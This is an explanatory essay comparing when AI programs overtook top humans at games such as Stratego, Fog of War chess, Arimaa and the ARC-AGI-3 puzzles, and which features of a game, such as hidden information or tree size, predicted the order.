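DeepNash learned to bluff. In one game it used an unrevealed Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an enemy Colonel as though the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent tried to capture the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy. In another game DeepNash had lost two high-ranking pieces but had revealed none of its remaining pieces, while its opponent had revealed several. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent and went on to win.

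### Did DeepNash match the best players?

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online games site Gravon. This put it third in both the site's ranking for the year and its all-time ranking, which goes back to 2002. Perolat and colleagues called this human expert level.

Sokota and colleagues, who built Ataraxos, deny that DeepNash reached the level of the best humans. Most players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit again. The first objection applies less to Gravon's all-time ranking, which includes players from its busier years, but a high rating there is still indirect evidence of DeepNash's level.

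Games against the top players are more informative. DeepNash won 19 and lost nine demonstration games against attendees at the 2023 world championship. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, but these results support their view. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

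### How Ataraxos learned

Sokota and colleagues first posted their paper on Ataraxos in November 2025 and have since revised and retitled it. Ataraxos also started from random play and learned by playing against itself. One network arranges the 40 pieces, filling one square at a time. Another, the move network, suggests moves and predicts the winner, as AlphaGo Zero's policy-value network does. Both networks learn from the results of the games.

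Regularization in Ataraxos pulls the networks towards random play. It starts strong and fades during training, while the changes to the move network get smaller. Large changes with weak regularization could make the program cycle between strategies without improving. Small changes from the start would make training too slow, and strong regularization to the end would leave the program playing too randomly. If regularization faded too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

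Sokota and colleagues also trained the move network only on moves that turned out much better or worse than predicted. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, made the program stronger.

After self-play ended, the researchers trained a belief network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. The identity of every piece is available in a self-play game, so each prediction can be compared with the truth. The network fills in the unknown pieces one at a time, and arrangements to which it assigns a higher probability come up more often. This lets Ataraxos work with a sample of plausible arrangements instead of listing all 10^33.

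### How Ataraxos chooses a move

During a game, Ataraxos goes through four steps each turn:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the enemy pieces.
2. For each move it is considering, Ataraxos plays on from these arrangements for 40 plies, with the move network choosing for both sides. It then averages the network's estimates of who is winning.
3. It treats these averages as if they came from training and makes one more learning step, which affects only the current decision.
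4. It picks a move at random using the updated probabilities.

Apart from a weak pull towards random play, the extra learning step sets the probability of move a to

P(a) ∝ π(a) × e^(Q(a)/0.02),

where π(a) is the move network's probability and Q(a) is the average from step 2. Diplodocus used the same kind of formula in Diplomacy, but with human habits in place of the program's own strategy. Suppose the network would choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, and the playouts rate B higher by 0.05, where a win is worth 1. Ataraxos then chooses B about 57 percent of the time.

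Like a poker program, Ataraxos cannot simply pick the best-looking action, because the averages are calculated for an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, and a real opponent may not. It therefore stays close to its trained strategy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from that strategy, its rating fell by 485 points, far below its rating without search. With the penalty, search added about 120 points, which would normally mean winning two-thirds of games against the network alone. Most of Ataraxos's strength therefore came from its training.

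### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world and 15 Dutch championships and has spent over 600 weeks ranked first. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks for $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four.

Ataraxos won 15 of the 16 games that had a winner. If each player had been equally likely to win each of these games, all 2^16 = 65,536 possible sequences of results would have been equally likely. Ataraxos wins exactly 15 games in 16 of those sequences and all 16 games in one, so the chance of a result at least this good would have been 17/65,536, or about one in 3,900.

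The calculation treats the games as independent, but Niemeijer could change tactics as he learned about the program, which should have helped him. Ataraxos did not adapt, and Niemeijer knew this, so unlike AlphaStar's first opponents he could reuse anything that worked. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped develop DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Twenty games are still too few to rule out a trick like the one that beats KataGo.

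At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost two. Together, these games and the match are good evidence that Ataraxos was superhuman in 2025.

### The fall in cost

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
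| World championship demonstration games | 19–9 (2023) | 38–2 (2025) |

DeepNash trained on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips for two to three months, a lead author recalled. Ataraxos trained on 16 Nvidia H100 graphics chips for a week, and its belief network took another four days on four of those chips. Ataraxos's main training run cost about a five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's.

Some of this saving came from a simulator that ran on the graphics chips and updated millions of boards per second, much as in the Generals.io project. Ataraxos also learned more from each game and training example, needing only about a thirtieth as many games and at most a hundredth as many examples. The totals cover only the final training runs, not salaries or earlier experiments, which can cost far more than the final run, as they did for OpenAI Five.

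### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

Barrage Stratego uses eight pieces per player instead of 40, which allows at most about 3 × 10^12 arrangements. Yet the hand-written Barrage programs could not beat even intermediate players, according to Perolat and colleagues. If the amount of hidden information decided when AI beat humans, programs should have mastered Barrage well before the full game.

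Sokota and colleagues trained a version of Ataraxos for Barrage and tested it against three of the four top-ranked players. Without search, it won 50-game series against the players ranked fourth (29–17, with four draws) and third (36–12, with two draws). It also beat Niemeijer, who was ranked first, 26–21 with three draws, a margin that could easily be luck. With search, it beat him 31–14 with five draws. Programs therefore overtook the best players in both versions of Stratego at about the same time, which suggests, as did the results on small Go boards, that the size of the game hardly mattered.

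They also applied the method to two card games. In Hanabi, players work together and can see everyone's cards except their own. With five players, there are more than 5 × 10^27 possible deals. In the two-player version, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25, a new record, using a hundredth of the computation that the previous record took. But it played with copies of itself, so, as with self-play in Diplomacy, the result does not show how well it would cooperate with people.

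In *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game, one player competes against a team of two. Ataraxos beat the two best earlier programs, but it did not play people. These results show that the method works beyond Stratego, but they do not establish a date for superhuman play in either card game.

### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The game ends when someone captures a king, and nobody announces a check. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro reached superhuman play in a very different way from Ataraxos. It relied entirely on search, without learning from playing the game, and ran on consumer hardware.

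Zhang and Sandholm calculated that a player may be unable to tell a billion positions apart, although a million is more typical. The methods that worked in poker have to consider an even larger set. If White has narrowed the possibilities to a million positions, then in some of them Black would be considering positions that White has already ruled out, and Black's best move would depend on what White would do there. Following this reasoning to the end can expand the set to 10^18 positions.

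Obscuro follows the chain only part of the way. It keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen. Each turn, it adds a random sample of at most a few hundred positions from this list to the search tree left over from its last move. It then drops any position if it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. A version of CFR, the method behind most strong poker programs, looks for an equilibrium in this small tree while other parts of the program extend the most promising lines. When time runs out, Obscuro chooses at random among at most three of its best moves.

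The method drops positions that could matter, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best strategy. Still, Obscuro scored 85 percent in 1,000 games against the best earlier program and won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength. In August 2024 it beat the top-ranked player 16–4. An equally good player would do that well only about once in 170 matches.

Obscuro's 20 games are weaker evidence than the Stratego match because they took only two days and each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Fast games probably suit a program, although people usually play Fog of War chess at this speed. The game has thousands of active players but far less professional competition than ordinary chess.

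Obscuro also had an advantage unavailable to a Stratego program, because it judged positions with the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced this function with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the full program scored 82 percent against the weakened version. The weakened version still scored 55 percent against the best earlier program, so the new search helped even without Stockfish's evaluation.

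### The same rules with a different method

Stratego's rules did not change between DeepNash and Ataraxos, so neither did any measure of its complexity. Yet in three years, programs went from losing to the best players to easily beating the best of them, for far less money. Programs were below top-human level in 2022 because they lacked a good enough method, not because they lacked computing power, since DeepNash had used much more of it than Ataraxos needed.

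It is harder to say which part of the method made the difference. The two programs had different networks, simulators and training schedules, and only Ataraxos used search. When Sokota and colleagues removed parts of Ataraxos one at a time, several removals made it noticeably weaker.

Hidden information may still have delayed machines by ruling out the methods that had worked in poker. Libratus beat the best poker players in January 2017, eight years before Ataraxos beat Niemeijer, and developing new methods presumably took some of that time. But few researchers were working on the problem, and Obscuro and Ataraxos found different ways around it within about a year of each other. A forecaster in 2022 who knew the rules and what DeepNash had cost could reasonably have expected the next step to cost even more.

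## Arimaa and ARC-AGI-3, two games designed to be hard for machines

Arimaa and ARC-AGI-3 were designed to be hard for machines, unlike Go and Stratego, which were made for people and took years of research to show how hard they were for programs. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented the board game Arimaa in 2002, and programs did not beat the best human players until 2015. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules the player has to work out. The leading models scored under 1 percent at first, but one scored over 99 percent a little more than five months later.

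Both games' designers had to decide in advance what would be hard for machines, so the results are a more direct test of those beliefs than results from games that happened to be hard.

### How Arimaa works

Syed started work on Arimaa after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The game uses a chess set with the pieces renamed. Each player has, from strongest to weakest, an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. A player wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

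A turn consists of up to four steps, which a player can divide among several pieces. Each step moves a piece one square. A piece can also use two steps to push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it. Four squares are traps, and a piece on a trap leaves the board unless a friendly piece stands beside it.

An Arimaa player can take four steps per turn and has about 30 options for each, which gives roughly 30^4 = 810,000 sequences. Many of these reach the same position in a different order, leaving about 17,000 distinct moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess and 250 in Go. The amount of searching that let Deep Blue look 13 plies ahead in chess would cover fewer than 5 plies in Arimaa.

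Syed also removed two things that help chess programs. Players arrange their own 16 pieces in their first two rows, in any of

16! / (8! × 2! × 2! × 2!) = 64,864,800

ways, so a program cannot memorise openings. Endgame databases are little use either, because an average game has only about eight captures, half as many as in chess.

### The prize

Syed offered $10,000 for a program that could beat each of three strong human players in a three-game series. The program had to run on an ordinary desktop computer, because Syed wanted to reward better software and thought a supercomputer might win by brute force. Home computers might eventually become fast enough to do the same, so the offer was due to end in 2020.

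Humans won the Arimaa Challenge every year from 2004 to 2014. In December 2014, the computer-chess researcher Ken Regan wrote in *The New Chess World Champion* that humans were "still comfortably defending" the prize, which had grown to $12,000. In 2015, David Wu's program Sharp won it with seven wins and two losses.

If the two sides had been equally good, Sharp would have had a 9 percent chance of winning at least seven of the nine games. It had also won 28 of 30 screening games against people. Wu wrote in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that Sharp had probably needed some luck and was not yet clearly better than the top players. So 2015 is a good date for when programs reached the level of the top players, but not for superhuman play.

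### How Sharp found good moves

Sharp used alpha-beta search, as chess programs do. This method saves the most work when it examines the best moves first, so Wu had to find a quick way to pick them out from among 17,000 moves.

At the start of each search, Sharp ranked all its legal moves by how likely an expert was to choose them. Wu described every move by its features, such as capturing a horse or defending a trap, and used several thousand games between strong players to estimate a strength for each feature. Multiplying the strengths of a move's features gives the strength of the move, and

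P(move) = strength of the move / total strength of all legal moves.

For example, suppose capturing a horse has a strength of 6 and defending a trap has a strength of 2. If one move does both, another only captures, and a third only defends, their strengths are 12, 6 and 2. If these are the only moves available, an expert would choose them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time.

When Wu tested the ranking on other games, the expert's move was in the top 1 percent of the list 81 percent of the time, and in the top 20 percent more than 99 percent of the time. Sharp could therefore search the lower-ranked moves less deeply with little risk.

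Ranking the moves took about a tenth of a second per position, too slow for positions deeper in the search. For 2015 Wu wrote code for these deeper positions that generated the moves most likely to matter, such as pushing an enemy piece near a trap or rescuing a threatened piece. These were only about 3 percent of the legal moves, or roughly 500, but the best of them was usually almost as good as the expert's choice. Sharp still searched the other moves, but up to four steps less deeply.

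Wu also changed how Sharp searched for moves. Earlier versions searched one step at a time, which kept the number of choices at each point to about 30. But if a promising four-step move turned out badly, the program had to examine every other move with the same first step before it could try one with a different first step. From 2014, Sharp kept complete moves and single steps in the same list, so it could try several promising moves in a row.

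Arimaa players try to place each piece near the enemy pieces it only just outranks, such as a camel near horses. When Wu added this principle to Sharp's hand-written function for evaluating positions, the program gained almost 80 rating points, about as many as it gained from the new move code, which improved its search.

Sharp's tournament-speed rating on the Arimaa website rose by 137 points between 2010 and 2014, then by 315 in the following year. At the earlier rate, Sharp would have reached the rating at which it won in about 2023, three years after the prize expired. Regan's remark was reasonable given the results available at the time.

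### Why Arimaa fell before Go

The program Sharp won the Arimaa Challenge in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, even though Arimaa has almost 70 times as many possible moves per turn. Sharp ran on a desktop computer and didn't use neural networks.

Most of the 17,000 moves are pointless, and Sharp could identify many of them from simple features. Wu could also write a good enough evaluation function by hand, which nobody had managed for Go. Programmers had tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the best Go programs, in Arimaa without much success. The method from chess worked in Arimaa but failed in Go, even though Arimaa has far more possible moves per turn.

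Arimaa's human players were probably also easier to beat than Go's. None of them had more than 13 years of experience with the game, while Go professionals have trained since childhood and can draw on centuries of accumulated knowledge. It's hard to say how much this difference explains why AI beat humans at Arimaa first, and how much the rules do.

The flaw in Syed's design, as Regan and Wu both pointed out, was that having many possible moves makes a game harder for people as well as machines. Wu thought people had an advantage in Arimaa instead because the pieces move slowly. A plan or a judgment about one corner of the board stays useful for several turns, so people can manage without searching much.

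Computers might also have beaten humans at Arimaa earlier if more people had worked on it. David Fotland stopped developing the program Bomb after 2005, but it kept winning the annual computer championship until 2008. Wu first entered in 2008, according to Harvard's engineering school, and was still an undergraduate three years later. Syed had hoped the challenge would lead to new kinds of AI, but a few programmers won it by improving the methods of computer chess.

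### A game without instructions

Unlike Arimaa, ARC-AGI-3 gives players few choices, but nobody tells them what the controls do or how to win. They see a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, a click on any cell. The game waits for each action, so fast reactions don't help.

In the game ls20, for example, the player steers a small block through a maze. The exit opens only if a symbol in the corner of the screen matches the one on the exit, and the player changes the symbol by moving over certain squares. The first level is easy once people notice this. Random play passes it once in 355 attempts. Later levels add new rules and combine them with earlier ones. The designers checked that a million random actions did not pass any of these levels.

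*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The human score of 100 percent therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

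S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

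At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as people do. A model that passed only the first of five levels, just within this limit, would score 1/25 × 1/15, or about 0.3 percent. The leading models were therefore struggling even with the introductory levels.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

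| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79–81% | |

The table shows scores on 55 games that the foundation keeps private. The first two scores come from an earlier set-up about as minimal as the standard one. The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the November scores, including 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which an earlier report put at 79 percent.

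The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that shows the model each screen and carries out its chosen action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses older material when the conversation gets too long.

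In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six.

The foundation originally decided to report official scores without any special harness, because people could build one around the games and so solve much of the problem for the model. It had good evidence for this concern, since a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no strategies for the games. The adapted set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because they also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while the standard one is better for comparing companies' models.

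In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credited OpenAI's harness for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent score. The harness clearly helped, but Astra scored 62.7 percent without it, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score from July. Most of the rise since March therefore came from better models.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The comparison favors the model, because the score counts only actions and a model can reason for any length of time before each one. The people received $5 for every game they finished in a 90-minute session, so they had more reason to play quickly than to save actions.

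### What the hidden rules did not prevent

The foundation believed that AI models could reason well only in subjects they knew well and where developers could check their answers automatically. Unfamiliar games were supposed to take away the advantage of knowledge. But the rules of each game are consistent and short enough to write down, and players can see at once after each action whether a guess about them was right. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They reported a score of 99 percent on the public games. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in its notes, inventing a shorthand for the state of the game and the effect of each control.

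Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation thought this had happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and keeping the test games private does not prevent it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model's ability to build such descriptions a real advance but said nobody knew how robust it was. The scores don't show whether Astra would do as well with longer rules or slow feedback.

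Like Syed, the foundation runs a contest with limited hardware, and entries have to work offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first entry to score 100 percent. Nobody had won that prize by early December 2026, but Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.6 percent. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.6 percent on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Limiting the hardware has delayed a perfect score but has not kept the test hard.

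### Does a low first score mean a test will last?

The foundation's own tests suggest that a low first score doesn't mean a test will stay difficult for long. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 contest scored about 20 percent in 2020, and that test remained difficult until 2024. ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.5 percent and lasted less than six months. Much more money and computing power went into AI in 2026 than in 2020, so the comparison doesn't show that tests with lower first scores are beaten sooner, but it doesn't suggest that they last longer either.

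A score near zero is also a poor measure of how far a model is from succeeding. In ARC-AGI-3 a model has to discover the rules, remember them and plan, and it fails if it lacks any one of these abilities. Supplying the missing ability can raise the score on many games at once. The scoring formula makes the rise steeper. A model that completes every level scores 4 percent if it takes five times as many actions as people, and 25 percent if it takes twice as many.

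After a contest deadline on 30 June 2026, ARC Prize still described the games as hard for AI, much as Regan had described Arimaa a few months before Sharp won. Both descriptions were accurate, but neither was a good guide to what happened in the following year. The amount of effort a test attracts may be a better guide. A handful of part-time programmers worked on Arimaa, while ARC-AGI-3 had the attention of the largest AI companies from the start.

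## All the games compared

AI usually beat humans later at games with larger game trees, hidden information or simultaneous moves. Exceptions such as Othello and Arimaa can make this pattern look weaker than it is. But much of the pattern comes from the long gap between AI's wins at board games in the 1990s and its later wins, and the difficult features tend to occur together in the same games. Researchers may also have tackled games in the order they expected to win them.

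The table lists the games by the date a program showed top-human play, or by the date of the last serious test if none has. A dash means there is no reliable date or estimate.

| Game | Legal moves per turn | Tree size | Hidden from a player | Simultaneous | Decisions per player | Sides | First serious program | Top-human play | Superhuman play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 10 | 10^58 | nothing | no | 29 | 2 | by 1980 | early 1990s | by 1994 |
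| Backgammon | 400 with dice | – | nothing | no | about 28 | 2 | by 1979 | by 1994 | not shown |
| Checkers | 2.8 | 10^31 | nothing | no | 35 | 2 | 1950s | 1994 | 1996 |
| Chess | 35 | 10^123 | nothing | no | 40 | 2 | by 1970 | 1997 | by 2007 |
| Limit hold'em | up to 3 | 10^17 | 1,225 hands | no | a few | 2 | early 2000s | 2008 | by 2015 |
| Arimaa | 17,000 | 10^390 | nothing | no | 46 | 2 | 2004 | 2015 | not shown |
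| Shogi | 92 | 10^226 | nothing | no | 58 | 2 | – | 2013–17 | by 2017 |
| Go | 250 | 10^360 | nothing | no | 75 | 2 | by 1986 | 2016 | 2017 |
| No-limit hold'em | thousands | 10^160 | 1,225 hands | no | a few | 2 | after 2006 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Six-player no-limit | thousands | – | 10^15 deals | no | a few | 6 | after 2017 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Dota 2, 17 heroes | 8,000–80,000 | over 10^78,000 | fog of war | yes | 20,000 per hero | 2 teams | 2017 | 2019 | not shown |
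| StarCraft II | 10^26 | over 10^26,000 | fog of war | yes | thousands | 2 | about 2010 | not shown by 2019 | not shown |
| Diplomacy | 10^14 with ten units | 10^600–10^1,000 | plans and private talks | yes | 20 | 7, negotiating | 1988 | 2022 | not shown |
| Fog of War chess | about 35 | about 10^123 | up to 10^9 positions | no | about 40 | 2 | – | 2024 | 2024 |
| Stratego | 22 | 10^450–10^535 | 10^33 arrangements | no | 160–190 | 2 | by 2011 | 2025 | 2025 |
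| Generals.io | hundreds | 10^2,900 | fog of war | yes | 730 | 2 | – | 2026 | 2026 |

Some of the tree sizes are very rough. The range for Diplomacy assumes a game of 20 turns, with about 10^31 combinations of orders per turn at the low end (the 22 units at the start) and 10^48 at the high end (34 units). The poker figures count states or decision points, because there is no standard estimate of end points.

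### Six board games without hidden information

We can test a feature by taking every pair of games and checking whether AI beat humans later at the game with more of that feature. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that fit this pattern minus the number that contradict it, divided by the total. It is 1 if every pair fits, 0 if half of them do and −1 if none does. We leave out ties and pairs whose order is unknown, and this version of tau is also called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma.

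Othello, checkers, chess, shogi, Arimaa and Go have neither dice nor hidden information. They form 15 pairs, but shogi's date is too uncertain to place it before or after Arimaa and Go, which leaves 13. In 11 of the 13, programs reached top-human level later at the game with the larger tree, so tau is (11 − 2)/13 = 0.69. The two exceptions are that programs reached this level at Othello slightly before checkers, and at Arimaa before Go. The result is the same for branching factor, because the six games have the same order by branching factor as by tree size. With the dates for superhuman play, 11 of 12 pairs fit and tau is 0.83.

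If tree size and date were unrelated, a match at least this close would happen 3 to 14 percent of the time, depending on shogi's true date. However, nine of the 11 pairs that fit compare a game AI won in the 1990s with one it won in 2013 or later. These nine pairs mostly repeat one fact, that AI won the three games with smaller trees before the long gap and the three with larger trees after it. Within the two groups, tree size correctly predicts the order of only two of four pairs.

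Adding backgammon shows how much the result depends on how we measure branching factor. If we include the dice, backgammon's branching factor is 400, which lowers the score for branching factor to 12 of 17 pairs. If we count only the 20 or so plays available after a roll, the score is 15 of 17.

Comparing programs from a single year avoids the effect of the long gap. Allis sorted eight games by the strength of their best programs in 1994. Programs were better than the champions at awari and Othello, and at grandmaster strength or above at checkers, draughts and chess. They were weaker at Chinese chess, Go and renju, a professional form of five in a row. Games from different groups form 21 pairs, and in 17 of these, programs were weaker at the game with the larger tree. They were weaker at the game with the higher branching factor in 18 pairs, and at the game with more positions in 19. All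 three measures therefore gave some indication of how hard a board game was for the programs of that time.

### All sixteen games

The next table repeats the test for all the games. The rows for tree size, decisions and branching factor leave out backgammon and six-player poker, which have no tree estimate. StarCraft II counts as later than any game dated 2019 or earlier, but its order relative to games dated after 2019 is unknown because nobody has tested a comparable program since.

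| Feature | Pairs that fit, top-human dates | Tau | Pairs that fit, superhuman dates | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hidden information | 59 of 62 | 0.90 | 41 of 43 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous moves | 41 of 45 | 0.82 | 33 of 33 | 1.00 |
| Tree size | 65 of 82 | 0.59 | 58 of 65 | 0.78 |
| Decisions per player | 60 of 82 | 0.46 | 51 of 64 | 0.59 |
| More than two sides | 19 of 26 | 0.46 | 14 of 18 | 0.56 |
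| Branching factor | 56 of 78 | 0.44 | 50 of 62 | 0.61 |

Only Diplomacy has negotiation, so the same test can't say much about it.

The scores for superhuman play look better partly because they leave out comparisons that count against tree size. Dota 2 has one of the largest game trees, but programs reached top-human level at it before they did at Diplomacy, Fog of War chess, Stratego and Generals.io. The superhuman scores exclude all four of these comparisons because Dota 2 has no date for superhuman play.

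Tree size is also a weaker predictor among recent games. For the ten games since 2013 that have an estimate, only 24 of 37 pairs fit, which is slightly better than chance, and tau is 0.30.

Hidden information predicts the order much better than rule complexity does, with AI generally beating humans later at games that have it. Leaving Hex aside, the only exceptions are that limit hold'em fell before shogi, Arimaa and Go. Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, adds four more. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) dates AI overtaking people on large Hex boards to 2020, later than at all three kinds of poker and at Dota 2. With Hex included, 63 of the 70 pairs of a game with hidden information and a game without it fit the pattern.

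AI also tended to win later at games with more hidden information. For the three kinds of poker, Fog of War chess and Stratego, we can estimate how many possibilities a player has to consider. In eight of nine pairs, AI won later at the game with more possibilities. The exception is six-player poker, which has more possibilities than Fog of War chess, but AI won at it earlier. Barrage Stratego weakens the pattern because programs overtook the best players at it and at full Stratego in about the same year.

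### Linked features and chosen targets

The games with simultaneous moves all hide information too, and StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io also have long matches and huge game trees. A late AI win at any of them is therefore evidence for each of several features. With so few games, no statistical method can reliably separate the effects of these features.

Pairs of games that differ in one main rule are more useful. Programs reached top-human level at chess in 1997 and at Fog of War chess, which uses the same board and pieces, in 2024. Zhang and Sandholm write that researchers have worked on hidden-information versions of chess for decades, so complete neglect can't explain the gap. But none of those projects had Deep Blue's resources, and it is impossible to say how many of the 27 years were due to hidden information. The gap was about nine years between limit hold'em and the version with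 free bet sizes, and almost zero between silent Diplomacy and Diplomacy with conversation.

The sixteen games are also not fully independent. Brown and Sandholm built two of the poker programs, and Brown also worked on Cicero. A breakthrough at one game often gave researchers most of what they needed for the next, so the dates of AI wins cluster even if the games' rules have little in common.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that researchers chose which games to work on, and when. Many poker researchers, for example, started with the smaller limit game. If researchers believe that complex games are harder, they will try the simpler ones first. The dates will then follow complexity even if complexity has no effect on how long a game takes to master. Games that no strong team has tried have no date, so the table can't show whether any would have been easy.

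OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it looked hard, which works against this bias. But OpenAI left out 100 of the 117 heroes, so it also partly chose the version of the game its AI mastered.

### Years and money

Differences in effort could explain many of the dates, as Allis suggested for Chinese chess. The game is a good test because it resembles Western chess and programs for both used similar methods. Allis estimated that Chinese chess has 10^48 positions and Western chess has 10^50. But the Chinese chess programs were weaker, and he expected them to stay several years behind. In 2013, Hsu still listed Chinese chess as a game in progress.

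The game tree of Chinese chess is about 10^27 times larger than that of Western chess, which could be part of the reason Chinese chess programs lagged behind. But Othello's tree is larger than checkers' by the same factor, and Othello programs were ahead of checkers programs.

Allis did not think neglect explained the weakness of Go programs. Mark Boon and Ken Chen, who wrote two of the strongest programs, were both 5-dan players, and there was a lot of prize money. Even so, a beginner could learn to beat the best programs within a few hundred games.

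The number of years since the first serious program is a poor measure of effort, because researchers neglected both checkers and Diplomacy for long periods.

The length of the successful projects is more informative. They took from about two and a half years for Dota 2 to eight for Deep Blue. Checkers, chess, limit hold'em, Arimaa, Diplomacy and Dota 2 form 14 pairs in which the projects differed in length, and the game with the larger game tree took longer in only four of them.

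This doesn't mean that larger games are easier, since the later projects had faster computers and could build on earlier methods. The comparison also includes only projects that succeeded, which leaves out DeepMind's work on StarCraft II. Still, the date a well-equipped team started work on a game seems to be a better predictor of when AI beat humans than the size of the game's tree.

### Computing power and simulators

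Better methods sharply cut the computing power a program needed, both from Libratus to Pluribus in poker and from DeepNash to Ataraxos in Stratego, each within three years. The rules of a game therefore did not determine how much computing power a program needed to play it.

Faster computers clearly helped, especially in chess. But forecasting from computing power means estimating how much of it a game requires, and a new algorithm can change that estimate by a factor of hundreds within a few years.

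For programs that learn by self-play, simulator speed may be more practical to measure. In the Generals.io project, Straka and colleagues found that their new simulator was 78 times faster than the old one on the same processor. Moving it to a graphics chip made it about 63 times faster again. Better software therefore contributed at least as much to the speedup as the chip did, while the game stayed the same.

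Sokota and colleagues make the same point about their Stratego program. They expect the method to work for many other decisions with hidden information, as long as someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. This condition is useful because forecasters can often check it in advance. It is easy to meet for most board games and much harder for tasks like Diplomacy that depend on how people respond.

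Practice games aren't enough by themselves, though, since DeepNash played far more of them than Ataraxos and was still the weaker program.

### The strength of human players

AI might take longer to win at games where professionals have trained full-time for years, because a program has to play better to beat them. In the table, chess, shogi, Go, the three kinds of poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2 have well-established professional play, and the other eight games have much less or none. If we pair each game in the first group with each game in the second, we know which one AI won at first in 59 pairs. AI won later at the professional game in 29 of them, about half, as we would expect by chance.

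The strength of human players may still matter. Popular games attract stronger players, but they also attract more researchers and money, and the two effects may cancel out. A superhuman program for Generals.io came late, even though the game has few players, because few people had tried to build one.

A program can beat strong professionals without playing nearly perfectly if they all share a habit it can exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, Libratus won partly by betting far more than the size of the pot, a tactic that was not then part of top-level poker.

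### The right method

Allis had a different explanation for why AI took longer to beat humans at some games. He thought the main obstacle in both Go and bridge was that programs could not learn from experience as people do. Deep search made up for this weakness in checkers and chess programs, but not in Go.

AlphaGo's success showed that this diagnosis was good, but knowing the obstacle did not let anyone predict when a program would overcome it. TD-Gammon had learned backgammon from self-play before Allis finished his thesis, but according to *Learning to Play*, self-play took many more years to reach champion level at a game as complex as Go.

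Tree size predicts the order better when the method stays the same. Programs reached top-human level at checkers, Othello, chess, shogi and Arimaa with alpha-beta search, and the game with the larger tree came later in eight of nine pairs. The three kinds of poker also came in order of tree size. Dota 2, Stratego and Generals.io, where programs learned by self-play without human games, did not. Dota 2 has by far the largest tree of the three but came first, because OpenAI spent far more on it than the other two projects could.

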